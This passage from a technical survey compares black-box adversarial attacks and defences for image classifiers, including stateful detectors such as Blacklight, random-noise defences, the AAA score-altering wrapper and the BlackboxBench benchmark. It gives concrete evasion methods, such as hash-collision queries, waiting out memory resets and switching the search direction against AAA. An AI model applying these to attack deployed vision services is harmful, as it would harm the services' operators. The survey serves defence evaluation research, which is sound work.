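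Feng and colleagues left the detectors running throughout, and their attacker didn't know which detector was in place or whether there was one, so the result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test setup. Blacklight's secrecy didn't protect it from such an attacker. Its salts and one-way hashes hide how it compares two images, but the attacker still learns the outcome from each rejection. Feng and colleagues also tried several changes to the detectors, and the adapted attacks kept a high success rate.

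A detector might work better if it didn't reveal its decisions. Li and colleagues considered returning misleading answers instead of rejections, but decided against it because the service would need more computation and would have to keep a record of the answers each user received. Harmless users whose images set off a false alarm would also get wrong answers without knowing it. The random delay before a ban in the 2019 detector also helps hide its decisions, but it lets more attack queries through in the meantime.

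### The detector and the attack of 2026

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposes a detector that uses the model's scores as well as the images. A detector that relies on similarity alone may mistake the many similar frames from a surveillance camera for an attack. But an attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the scores of successive attack queries should be related in time. The detector first collects groups of similar queries, then checks whether the scores within each group show that relation. Because the second phase removes false alarms, the first can flag the weaker resemblances that the adapted attacks of 2023 leave between queries. The provider can run the check even if it returns only labels, because it always has the scores.

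Lee and colleagues also point out a weakness in how Blacklight compares images. They define the similarity that a detector should ideally measure as

D(x, y) = min d(x′, y′),

where x′ and y′ range over all small sections of the two images and d is an ordinary distance. Computing this for every pair of images takes too long, so detectors use hashes as a shortcut. An attacker can look for images that are close by the full measure but have different hashes. Lee and colleagues built such an attack on top of the Boundary Attack and got past Blacklight with much less probing than Feng's group had needed. Their own detector compares randomly chosen sections and keeps the choice secret.

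They report a true-positive rate of up to 1.00 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for other leading detectors. The attacks they name are the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, SimBA and Square Attack. They also claim robustness to the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues, which had broken earlier detectors. Feng's method was designed to avoid similarity checks, so robustness to it does not establish that the detector would withstand an attacker who also disguises the pattern in the scores.

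Confidence in these figures is premature for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues assume that the scores of harmless video frames are independent over time, which is doubtful when a person walks slowly through the picture. Second, a false-positive rate of 0.06 is high when attacks are rare. If one sequence in 10,000 is an attack, the detector raises about 600 false alarms for each attack.

New attacks are still tested against Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack on models that return only labels. The attack uses the image's frequency content to choose a promising first direction without any queries, then refines that direction by flipping the sign of the change in whole regions. It is designed for very small query budgets, sometimes under 100, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight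 detected 0% of the attacks.

The small number of queries can't fully explain how the new attack evades Blacklight. Li and colleagues had cut older attacks to 50 queries, and Blacklight still caught all runs of four attacks and 89% of the Boundary Attack's. The new attack's queries must also differ more from each other. But by January 2026 Blacklight had been open to attack for over two years, so evading it is weak evidence about current detectors. Lee and colleagues published their detector five months after the new attack but don't include that attack among those they list. Neither paper reports a result for the new attack against the new detector.

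### Why the results don't compare with those of other defences

The score of a stateful detector depends on how the service is run, as well as on the model, attack and budget that determine an ordinary defence's score. For example, the 2019 detector offers real protection if an account costs the attacker ten dollars and none if accounts are free, even though the attack succeeds 100% of the time in both cases.

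The length of the memory matters just as much. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset, when the service empties its store of past queries. With a reset every 24 hours, the fastest attack on a CIFAR-10 model took 1,092 days. With hourly resets, the same number of resets would take about 45 days. A longer memory slows the attacker down but needs more storage and produces more accidental matches. A benchmark that only sets a limit of 10,000 queries per image doesn't measure time, so it can't capture these effects.

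Standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ from ordinary traffic. They consist mostly of unrelated pictures, which is the easiest case for a detector that looks for similar ones, whereas real users send video frames, several shots of the same object and copies of popular images. An attacker can also mix in harmless images or spread the attack over many accounts, and Lee and colleagues include both in their threat model. Their false-positive rate is for detecting attacks in mixed sequences, while Li and colleagues counted single harmless images, so 0.06 and 0.0037 measure different things.

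Stateful detectors can't stop a transfer attack that sends one finished image, so Chen et al. and Li et al. both propose adding ensemble adversarial training. Li et al. tested such a combination on CIFAR-10 and reported that no transfer attacks succeeded. But they used Papernot et al.'s 2016 surrogate method, which is weaker than the transfer attacks that had already beaten ensemble-trained networks at NIPS 2017.

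## Since 2021: random noise and altered scores

Another group of defences slightly changes the answer to each query, so that an attacker who compares two answers draws the wrong conclusion. Unlike stateful detectors, these defences don't need a record of past queries. Some add random noise, and others alter the scores by a fixed rule. Most work on a finished model without retraining and take almost no computing time.

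### Noise on the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a little random noise on the incoming image is enough to stop most query attacks. They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A few months later, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the same idea mathematically. Their Random Noise Defense (RND) draws fresh noise for every query and returns

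f(x + νv).

Here v contains one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and ν sets the noise strength. At ν = 0.02, a typical pixel value changes by about 5 of the 255 brightness steps.

An attacker who estimates gradients from differences between answers now computes

ĝ = [L(x + μu + νv₁) − L(x + νv₂)] / μ · u,

where L is the margin loss, u a random direction and μ the attacker's step size. Suppose that a step of 0.001 truly lowers the margin by 0.002, which is a slope of −2. If the noise shifts each answer by about 0.02 up or down, the difference between two answers is off by about 0.028. Dividing by 0.001 turns this into an error of about 28 in the slope, and the true value of −2 disappears in it.

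The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. With a step of 0.05, the same noise causes an error of only about 0.6. Qin and colleagues therefore conclude that the protection depends on the ratio of noise to step size, ν/μ. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-estimating attack NES hardly ever failed when both were 0.01. In their view, Byun's group and Dong and colleagues, in their 2020 benchmark, overestimated the protection from small noise because they didn't consider larger steps. But larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8% when the attacker raised μ from 0.01 to 0.05.

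Random search suffers in a different way. Square Attack keeps a change if the margin falls, and noise can reverse that comparison. Qin and colleagues prove that the probability of a reversal is at most

2Cν√d / |h|,

where h is the true change in the margin, d the number of pixel values and C a limit on how fast the score can change. This result is weaker than it may look. It caps how often the noise misleads the attacker, but a defender needs a guarantee that the noise misleads them at least so often. Their theorem on gradient estimation has the same gap, because it limits the attacker's error from above. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, make this criticism and add that the theorem's assumptions about the smoothness of the model are too restrictive in practice.

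Stronger noise also makes the model misclassify ordinary images more often. To reduce these errors, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on noisy training images, which allowed it to tolerate a ν of 0.05. The table shows their results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. For each attack, they used the step size and number of averaged answers, up to ten, that worked best.

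| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR, NES | ASR, SignHunter | ASR, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 93.60% | 95.0% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| RND with fine-tuning, ν = 0.05 | 92.40% | 48.4% | 59.3% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 19.3% | 52.4% | 50.1% |
| RND with adversarial training, ν = 0.05 | 87.40% | 15.8% | 26.3% | 27.0% |

On its own, RND lowered clean accuracy by 3 percentage points and stopped few Square Attacks. On ImageNet, it stopped about 10% of them and lowered clean accuracy from 74.90% to 73.00%. It was much more useful when added to an adversarially trained model, where it reduced the success rate of Square Attack by 23.1 points and clean accuracy by about 2 points. Such a model is less sensitive to noise, so the defender can add more.

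Later papers often cite better figures for RND alone. The most important of the score-altering papers, described below, tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same ν of 0.02, and the model still classified 49.15% of images correctly under Square Attack. That test used a smaller perturbation limit (8/255) and a quarter as many queries, and the attack did not average any answers.

### Noise on the logits and inside the network

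Developers have also added noise at later points in the model. In 2022, Aithal and Li proposed adding it to the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. In 2024, Hung-Quang and colleagues instead added noise to the features, the intermediate values inside the network, and found that the layer just before the output was a good place for it.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, compared both methods with RND. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, logit noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.44 points, feature noise by 0.64 and RND at ν = 0.02 by 3.44. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 66.19% of the images against logit noise, 70.94% against feature noise and 79.02% against RND. At least on this model, adding noise later in the network gave somewhat better protection and reduced accuracy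 less. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, however, Square Attack succeeded more often against logit noise (87.78%) than against RND (75.45%).

Feature noise is also harder to install, because the defender needs access to the inside of the network and has to find a suitable noise level for each model. Dashtbani and colleagues chose levels from 0.35 to 3.0 for four networks.

### Averaging the answers

An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same image k times and average the answers. If the noise in one answer has standard deviation σ, then

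standard deviation of the average = σ / √k,  queries needed = k × (queries without averaging).

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many queries. Suppose a change to the image lowers the true margin by 0.1, and each answer contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. An attacker who compares single answers misjudges the change about 41% of the time. Averaging 25 answers per image reduces the error rate to about 12%, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 1%.

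When the noise is added to the input, the average score approaches the noisy model's expected score, which differs slightly from the original model's score. This difference hardly matters to the attacker, who has to fool the noisy model.

Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has a limited effect, since one term in their error bound remains however many answers the attacker averages. But this is again an upper bound, so the attacker's actual error may be much smaller. In their experiments, the effect depended on the attack. With 10,000 queries in total, averaging ten answers lowered the success rate of NES on ImageNet from 23.8% to 21.9%, because the attack could take fewer steps. For Square Attack, which was already stronger, averaging raised the success rate from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet and from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10. The Square Attack figures are the relevant ones, because an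 attacker can choose the attack that gains the most.

Dashtbani and colleagues tried larger values of k. The table gives the success rates of Square Attack on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at a budget of 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries per image for every k.

| Defence | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 89.84% | 82.70% | 96.97% | 92.79% | 83.69% |
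| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 79.02% | 74.17% | 94.94% | 91.38% | 84.92% |
| Logit noise | 66.19% | 69.91% | 87.18% | 88.94% | 84.36% |
| Feature noise | 70.94% | 71.59% | 84.89% | 86.57% | 83.85% |

Averaging ten answers per image worked no better than using single answers against input noise, and only slightly better against the other two defences. With 25 or 50 answers, the attack succeeded at least 84% of the time against every defence. At 100 answers most of the success rates fell again, presumably because the limit of 10,000 queries left too few steps.

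The exact size of the jump from k = 10 to k = 25 is uncertain because the figures come from separate runs, one with 2,000 images and the others with 1,000. Some of the successes may also be accidental errors caused by the noise. Even so, an evaluator who stopped at ten answers would have overestimated all three defences.

A provider could prevent this kind of averaging by calculating the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same answer. But the attacker could then change a single pixel by one brightness step in each query and average the answers for these almost identical images.

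### Scores that mislead by design

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence called AAA that uses no randomness, so the attacker has no noise to average out. It changes only the logits, after the model has made its prediction. The label stays the same, but the margin between the top two classes often widens when the attacker makes progress.

AAA divides the possible values of the true margin L into intervals of length τ and finds the middle of the interval that L lies in:

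M = (⌊L/τ⌋ + ½) · τ.

It then calculates the margin to report. There are two versions:

- AAA-linear: L′ = M − α(L − M), with α = 1
- AAA-sine: L′ = L − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(L − M)/τ)), with α = 0.7

Chen and colleagues set τ to 6. For true margins between 0 and 6, M is 3, and the formulas give these values:

| True margin | AAA-linear reports | AAA-sine reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
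| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

Suppose an attacker has an image with a true margin of 5.0 and finds a change that lowers it to 4.0, closer to misclassification at 0. But under AAA-linear the reported margin rises from 1.0 to 2.0, so Square Attack discards the change. It would keep a change that raised the true margin to 5.9, because the reported margin would fall to 0.1. The search then ends up at a true margin just below 6, where almost every further step raises the reported margin. To escape, the attacker would have to find a single change that moves the image across the whole interval.

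With AAA-sine, the reported margin moves in the same direction as the true margin near the ends of each interval and in the opposite direction in the middle. An attacker who starts at a true margin of 5.0 can lower it to about 4.3 before getting stuck. The curve has no sudden jumps between intervals, so the attacker has fewer clues about the defence.

AAA is also meant to return useful confidence scores. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. AAA searches for logits that come close to both the misleading margin and a calibrated confidence for the top class. The search took about 0.15 milliseconds per image in Chen and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-10, AAA-linear lowered the average calibration error from 3.52% to 2.46%. Dashtbani and colleagues later confirmed an improvement for AAA-sine on their own model, from 2.68% to 2.20%.

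Individual scores can move far from their original values even when calibration is good on average. The top class can have a probability of up to 99% if the top two logits differ by 5.0, but only up to 73% if they differ by 1.0. A user who relies on the confidence of individual predictions may notice the change.

### The original claims for AAA

Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear with up to 2,500 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a Wide ResNet protected by AAA-linear kept 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack. The same network kept 0.09% without a defence and 49.15% with RND, and an adversarially trained one kept 67.44%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the figures were 62.51% for AAA-linear, 9.25% without a defence, 50.54% with RND and 51.11% with adversarial training. AAA-linear didn't reduce accuracy on clean images, whereas the adversarially trained models were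 8 to 11 points less accurate on them than the ordinary ones. AAA-linear also did best against most of the other attacks, but RND, for example, was slightly ahead under NES on one ImageNet model.

On CIFAR-10, the protected model's accuracy fell from 94.84% to 81.36% within the first 100 queries of the attack, and then only to 80.59% after 2,500. This suggests that more queries barely help an attacker who keeps minimising the reported margin, but they might still help one who uses a different method.

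Chen and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence, but with only 100 queries per image. An attacker who always looked for a higher margin instead of a lower one reduced the accuracy of AAA-linear from 81.36% to 57.31%. One who searched in both directions reduced it to 62.91%. The same attackers reduced the accuracy of AAA-sine from 78.34% under the standard attack to 76.41% and 76.69%, respectively. Fu and colleagues say that reviewers' comments revealed the weakness of AAA-linear, and that the sine version was the response.

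### When the attacker changes direction

AAA-sine misleads an attacker who always minimises the reported margin and also one who always maximises it, but it can't mislead both at the same point on the curve. Fu and colleagues used this in a simple modification of Square Attack:

1. Minimise the reported margin as usual.
2. After 23 proposals in a row without an improvement, start keeping changes that raise the margin.
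3. After another 23 proposals without success, go back to minimising, and so on.

Under AAA-sine, the attacker first minimises the reported margin until the true margin is about 4.3. Maximising the reported margin can then lower the true margin to about 1.7, and minimising it again takes the true margin to 0. At 4.3 the reported margin rises in both directions, so the attacker may go the wrong way, but they can try again after the next stall. The modification needs no estimate of τ or model of the curve.

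Fu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, that the undefended models classified correctly. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 2,500 queries. The table gives the share of images that the models still classified correctly after the attack.

| Model and attack | No defence | RND, ν = 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50, standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% |
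| WideResNet-50, switching | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| RegNet-Y, standard | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% |
| RegNet-Y, switching | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% |
| MaxViT-T, standard | 15.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 91.9% |
| MaxViT-T, switching | 39.1% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 40.6% |

AAA-linear had looked the best of the three defences under the standard attack on all three models, but it was the worst under the switching attack. The results were similar with 1,500 queries and ℓ2 changes of length 10. On WideResNet-50, AAA-sine fell from 70.7% to 50.6% and AAA-linear from 87.4% to 26.9%.

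RND now seems better than AAA, but the comparison is unfair to AAA. Fu and colleagues tried four versions of Square Attack. Two of them sometimes accept a worse result to escape a trap, which is the natural way to adapt the attack to AAA, but none averages repeated answers, which is the natural way to adapt it to RND. They also ran each experiment only once, and chose the limit of 23 proposals because it gave the attacker the greatest advantage.

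Dashtbani and colleagues published much the same attack in July 2026 under the name Pendulum. They tested it on AAA-sine with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18, a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The attack success rate rose from 45.80% to 74.88% when the attacker switched after 5 unsuccessful steps, and to 81.42% when the attacker switched after 10. The paper describes the larger gain as an improvement of more than 35%, meaning 35.62 percentage points. The number of successes rose by 78%.

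The gain required many more queries, with successful attacks averaging 115 queries for the standard method and 2,946 for the better Pendulum version. This is partly because the standard attack succeeded only on easy images, but the Pendulum attacker also spends many queries waiting for stalls and moving in the wrong direction. AAA-sine therefore still slows an attacker who has adapted to it. Dashtbani and colleagues used a shorter interval (τ = 4), which may have weakened the defence somewhat, but Fu and colleagues found the same weakness at the original value of 6.

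Chen and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks are impractical because a real attacker doesn't know which defence a service uses and would need extra queries and effort to find out. Fu and colleagues' results weaken this argument. On an undefended WideResNet-50, the switching attack left 5.9% of the images intact, compared with 1.6% for the standard attack, so an attacker who used it without first checking for AAA would lose little if there was no defence. The loss would be larger on MaxViT-T, where the share of intact images rose from 15.1% to 39.1%, but the attacker could begin with the standard attack and try the switching attack only on the images that survived.

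### Attackers who ignore the scores

An attacker can also ignore the altered scores and use only the predicted label. AAA keeps that label unchanged, so a decision-based attack receives the same answers and succeeds equally often with or without the defence. Brendel and colleagues had already named resistance to simple defences as an advantage of label-only attacks in 2017. The AAA paper and the 2026 work on label-preserving wrappers both acknowledge this limit.

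Random noise on the image, the logits or the features is a partial exception because it sometimes changes the label. This happens mostly near the decision boundary, where decision-based attacks make many of their queries. But the attacker can send such an image several times and take the most frequent label, which requires extra queries, as averaging scores does.

The defenders reply that label-only (decision-based) attacks need too many queries. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, a strong score-based attack may need only dozens of queries, whereas a decision-based one needs thousands. Chen and colleagues compared Square Attack with RamBo, a decision-based attack from 2022, on CIFAR-10, giving each 2,500 queries. They ran RamBo on the undefended model, but the result should also apply to AAA because its labels are practically the same.

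| ℓ2 budget | Square Attack, no defence | Square Attack, AAA-linear | RamBo, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 92.63% | 94.78% |
| 1.0 | 2.22% | 90.01% | 94.74% |
| 1.5 | 0.31% | 82.38% | 94.10% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 72.99% | 69.50% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 63.46% | 10.38% |

The figures are the model's accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker. Up to a budget of 1.5, RamBo barely reduced accuracy, and the defenders' reply holds. But at 2.5, it left only 10.38% accuracy. Chen and colleagues report 63.46% for AAA-linear at that budget, but an attacker who ignored the scores would do far better with the same number of queries. A budget of 2.5 is large for CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is the usual choice, so the result matters mainly for attackers who can tolerate more visible changes.

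The limit of 2,500 queries also favours the defence. Decision-based attacks approach the original image gradually, so with more queries they can succeed within smaller perturbation budgets. Some label-only attacks need far fewer queries than RamBo, including RayS at a large perturbation budget and the attack Liu's group published in January 2026.

Chen and colleagues also point out that attackers have no reason to stop using the scores as long as a service returns them. That is true of an undefended service, but AAA gives attackers a reason to rely on labels instead. If AAA worked perfectly, the scores would give an attacker no advantage over labels alone, and a provider could get the same protection by not returning scores. The advantage of a wrapper such as AAA is that legitimate users can still have them.

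## 2021 to 2025: attack papers compared on equal terms

AAA-linear looked like the best of three defences until Fu and colleagues changed one rule in Square Attack. Developers of defences usually test with an attack that an earlier paper called the strongest, so an error in that paper carries over into theirs. Suppose attack A seems better than attack B only because its developers compared it with a weak version of B. A defence team then tests with A, which breaks 60 of 100 images, and reports a robust accuracy of 40%. If a well-run B would have broken 90, the true figure is at most 10%. Between 2021 and 2025, several groups checked how well attack papers' claims hold up against one another.

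### Published results side by side

In *Back in Black*, Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues surveyed 20 attacks that appeared between March 2019 and February 2021. Seven were score-based, seven were decision-based, three were transfer attacks, and three fitted none of these groups. The researchers found that new attack papers often didn't compare their methods with other leading attacks. They therefore collected the 20 papers' published results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and worked out the threat model behind each success rate, because two rates are comparable only if their threat models match.

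State-of-the-art claims often don't hold up. Attacks work under different limits: Square Attack keeps every pixel value within ε of the original, CornerSearch limits how many pixels change, ColorFool recolours the image without any norm limit, and Patch Attack replaces an area of the image. No conversion exists between these limits, so a success rate of 90% for one attack and 80% for another doesn't show which is stronger. Attacks of the same type can also need different data. Some transfer attacks use part of the target's training data, while DaST, from 2020, needs none.

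Suya and colleagues object that surveys of this kind draw conclusions from numbers others measured in incompatible settings. Stating the threat model beside each number reduces that danger, but making the missing comparisons requires running the attacks again under the same conditions.

### Giving rival attacks the same information

Suya and colleagues did this for two cases. In the first, the service returns scores for only the top few classes. Their taxonomy included only one attack designed for this setting, a 2018 version of NES, so they built another from Square Attack.

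Suya and colleagues assume an attacker who wants one particular target class and sees only the top class's score. An ordinary targeted attack couldn't measure its progress here, because the target class's score is hidden at the start. The NES version avoids this by starting from an image of the target class and moving it towards the original photograph while keeping the target class on top. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same starting point. The NES version also uses a fixed threshold on the loss to decide when to move closer to the photograph. This didn't work for Square Attack, so they started with a threshold of 1 and halved it after every ten rounds without progress.

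With up to 100,000 queries, the new attack clearly beat the NES version and reached a success rate of more than 30%. But SignFlip, an existing label-only attack, beat it at most query counts without using the score. An attacker who receives a label and a score can always ignore the score, so the extra information can't put them at a disadvantage. Attacks on top-k scores are just less developed. Anyone who tested a defence for such a service only with the attack designed for top-k scores would have overestimated the defence, because a better label-only attack was already available.

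In the other case, Tashiro and colleagues had shown that their score-based attack, ODS-RGF, needed fewer queries than Square Attack. However, ODS-RGF takes its search directions from surrogate models, and Square Attack had used none. Suya and colleagues added surrogates to Square Attack in Hybrid-Square, which builds an adversarial example on the four surrogates, tries it on the target, and runs Square Attack only if that fails.

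| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as plain Square Attack but more than ten times as many as the hybrid. The original comparison had mostly measured the value of having surrogates. The idea behind the hybrid predated ODS-RGF, so Tashiro and colleagues could have tested against such a hybrid.

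The average of 117 queries suggests that the prepared example was enough to fool the model on most images. In those cases, the attack succeeded before it began any search that the wrappers described in the previous section could have misled.

### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares far more attacks in a common test. It includes 16 score-based, 13 decision-based and 30 transfer attacks. The team ran 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack on one model under one setting, and 13,332 of these were of transfer attacks.

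Zheng and colleagues tested the query attacks on six CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, five of which had adversarial training. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. They ran each attack in a targeted and an untargeted version, with perturbations limited to 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm or 3 in the ℓ2 norm. The query limit was 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would have failed completely with 10,000. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across five different samples of 1,000 ImageNet images, which suggests that 1,000 images are enough.

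The table shows the leading attacks on ImageNet. The query attacks targeted a ResNet-50. The transfer attacks used it as their surrogate and are ranked by their average success rate over 17 target models.

| What the attacker sees | Best attack overall | Best random search |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | MCG | Square Attack |
| Label only | CISA | RayS |
| Nothing (transfer, untargeted) | SIA | – |
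| Nothing (transfer, targeted) | Bayesian Attack | – |

MCG and CISA use surrogate models to guide their queries, while Square Attack and RayS don't, so the ranking repeats the unequal comparison that Suya and colleagues had criticised. Hybrid-Square would have been a fairer comparison for MCG, but the benchmark doesn't include it. The results establish that an attacker with a suitable surrogate should use it, but not that MCG's more elaborate method is better than trying a transferred image first.

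The gap between attacks also depends on the perturbation budget. At 32/255, every score-based attack except NES succeeded on all images, so a test at that size can hardly distinguish them. At 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both reached 31%, so any advantage MCG had there could only be that it used fewer queries.

The choice of network affects the results even without a defence. ConvNeXt and ViT, two newer designs, generally took more queries to fool and withstood more attacks than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so a defence can look better on either of them than on ResNet-50. A paper should also report results for the undefended network, as *Beware the Black-Box* did.

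### Steps, running time and visibility

A transfer attacker sends one finished image, so the query count doesn't measure the work that went into making it. Papers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps on the surrogate, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks have no real standard, but one well-known paper used 40 steps. Suya and colleagues argue that comparing at equal steps is unfair, because a step can take much longer in one attack than in another, and an attacker cares only about the time available.

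One comparison covered 11 attacks of very different speeds on 100 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and four ordinary networks as surrogates. After 100 steps of a targeted attack on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM but ran nearly twice as fast. When each attack had 30 minutes for every five images, MIDI-FGSM came out ahead. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough, which still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack, Admix-FGSM.

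With 100 images, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points at a success rate of 80%, so the slight lead of SMI-FGSM may have been due to chance, but the rise from 20% to 80% is too large for chance to explain. A developer who stopped such an attack early would have counted the images it hadn't yet reached as successes for the defence. Running time is also an imperfect measure, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code.

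More steps don't always help the attacker. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, the success rate of one untargeted attack peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates (the attacker's own models) kept rising. The attacker can't see this peak, because the success rate on the surrogates reaches 100% almost immediately. Someone evaluating a defence has access to the target, so they can record the success rate against it after every step.

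Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in untargeted attacks that keep a running total of past gradients, as TSAIL's attack did in 2017. Four of these did best at the 10 steps recommended in their original papers and then got worse, while most other attacks improved up to about 50 steps. Whether a comparison uses 10 steps or 50 therefore affects which group it favours. Zheng and colleagues traced the decline to the running total, which grows until it pushes the image in the wrong direction. Using smaller steps or occasionally resetting the total brought success rates at 50 steps back to about their best level or above.

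Such settings can make a newer attack look like progress when its developers have only tuned it better. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues used the settings from each original paper where it gave any, and searched for good ones where it didn't. This runs each attack as its inventors intended, but it also preserves any differences in how carefully they tuned their attacks. DI²-FGSM, an attack from 2019, still beat some of its successors. It randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, much like the defence that came second at NIPS 2017.

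Zhao and colleagues published an evaluation of transfer attacks in 2022. Zheng and colleagues say it covers 23 attacks and describe it as the first large-scale evaluation of its kind. Suya and colleagues report that it tested how well several defences withstand untargeted attacks at a fixed perturbation budget, and compared how visible the attacks' changes are under the same norm limit. Comparing visibility addresses a weakness of nearly every benchmark so far. A norm limit is supposed to keep changes hard to notice, but two changes of the same size can look quite different.

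In BlackboxBench, the perturbation budget affects how attacks rank. Four of its transfer attacks, FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA, try to weaken the features of the true class or make the image resemble something else. They did very well with large budgets but lost more effectiveness than the other attacks when the budget shrank. In one example, IAA changed a photograph of a dam until the model classified it as a bubble. This worked only once the bubble-like patterns had become obvious, with a budget of up to 0.12, four times the benchmark's usual limit. An attacker who also has to get past a human reviewer might do better with a lower-ranked attack, and a defence that stops only conspicuous attacks would do little to stop that attacker.

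Comparing query attacks by running time can also reverse their ranking. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception v3. BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model of the answers to choose each query, succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS succeeded far more often in the same running time. The better attack depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or computing power. When attacks could see full scores, Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures.

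### Defended models in BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues also ran their query attacks against two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models, random input noise (RND) and both versions of AAA. They used targeted attacks on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries.

Adversarial training substantially lowered the attacks' success rates but had little effect on the number of queries. One of the two models had trained on changes of only 1/255, less than a seventh of what the attacker could use, so the test hardly favoured this defence. However, that model was much less accurate on unaltered images, classifying 43.46% correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

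RND mainly increased the number of queries attacks needed. Many attacks still succeeded about as often as on the undefended model, or slightly less often. This fits the earlier results on averaging.

AAA clearly reduced the success rates of score-based attacks, and the attacks that succeeded did so with fewer queries. But Zheng and colleagues' results don't justify their conclusion that it is "an ideal lightweight defense method". MCG remained the most successful score-based attack against all the defences, with a success rate only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended model, probably because it takes much of its guidance from surrogate models, whose outputs AAA can't alter. The low query counts are also less impressive than they seem, because the benchmark averages queries over successful attacks only. And unlike the attacks of 2026, none of the attacks tested changed direction when it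 got stuck.

The label-only attacks had widely different success rates. OPT and Sign-OPT, which estimate gradients from labels, often failed on every image when a defence was present. Three later attacks of the same family reached about 40% success. SFA and RayS, which search at random, succeeded more than 70% of the time against adversarial training and against RND. A developer whose only label-only test was Sign-OPT could have reported almost complete protection for a model that RayS would usually fool. AAA wasn't part of this comparison because it leaves the labels unchanged.

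### What a test with Square Attack alone leaves out

Many defence papers rely on Square Attack for their main black-box result, and some use no other score-based attack. This practice began before BlackboxBench. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2019 that their attack beat earlier score-based ones on three datasets, and AutoAttack included it from 2020. *NCIS* (2021), which describes a defence that cleans up incoming images, used Square Attack as its only score-based test because it was efficient and the best available. The test allowed just 300 queries per image, although the paper notes that the attack needs more than that to succeed. Chen and colleagues used Square Attack for the main results on AAA in 2022 and repeated those runs with five random seeds. The results were stable across the repeats, but this doesn't show how AAA would do against a different attack.

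BlackboxBench partly supports the choice of Square Attack, which was the best random search in its group. The attack is also easy to run and needs no surrogate. But Djilani and colleagues point out that its performance varies a good deal between networks and datasets, and that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks. On Inception v3, Suya and colleagues found that about 35% of images were already misclassified at the first query, which adds random stripes before the attacker has received any feedback. A wrapper that only alters scores can't protect these images, because the label is already wrong. If a paper reports that the attack succeeds on 45% of images against such a wrapper on that model, the search after the first query contributed only about 10 percentage points.

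Several kinds of attacker remain untested when a paper uses Square Attack alone:

- One who sees or uses only labels.
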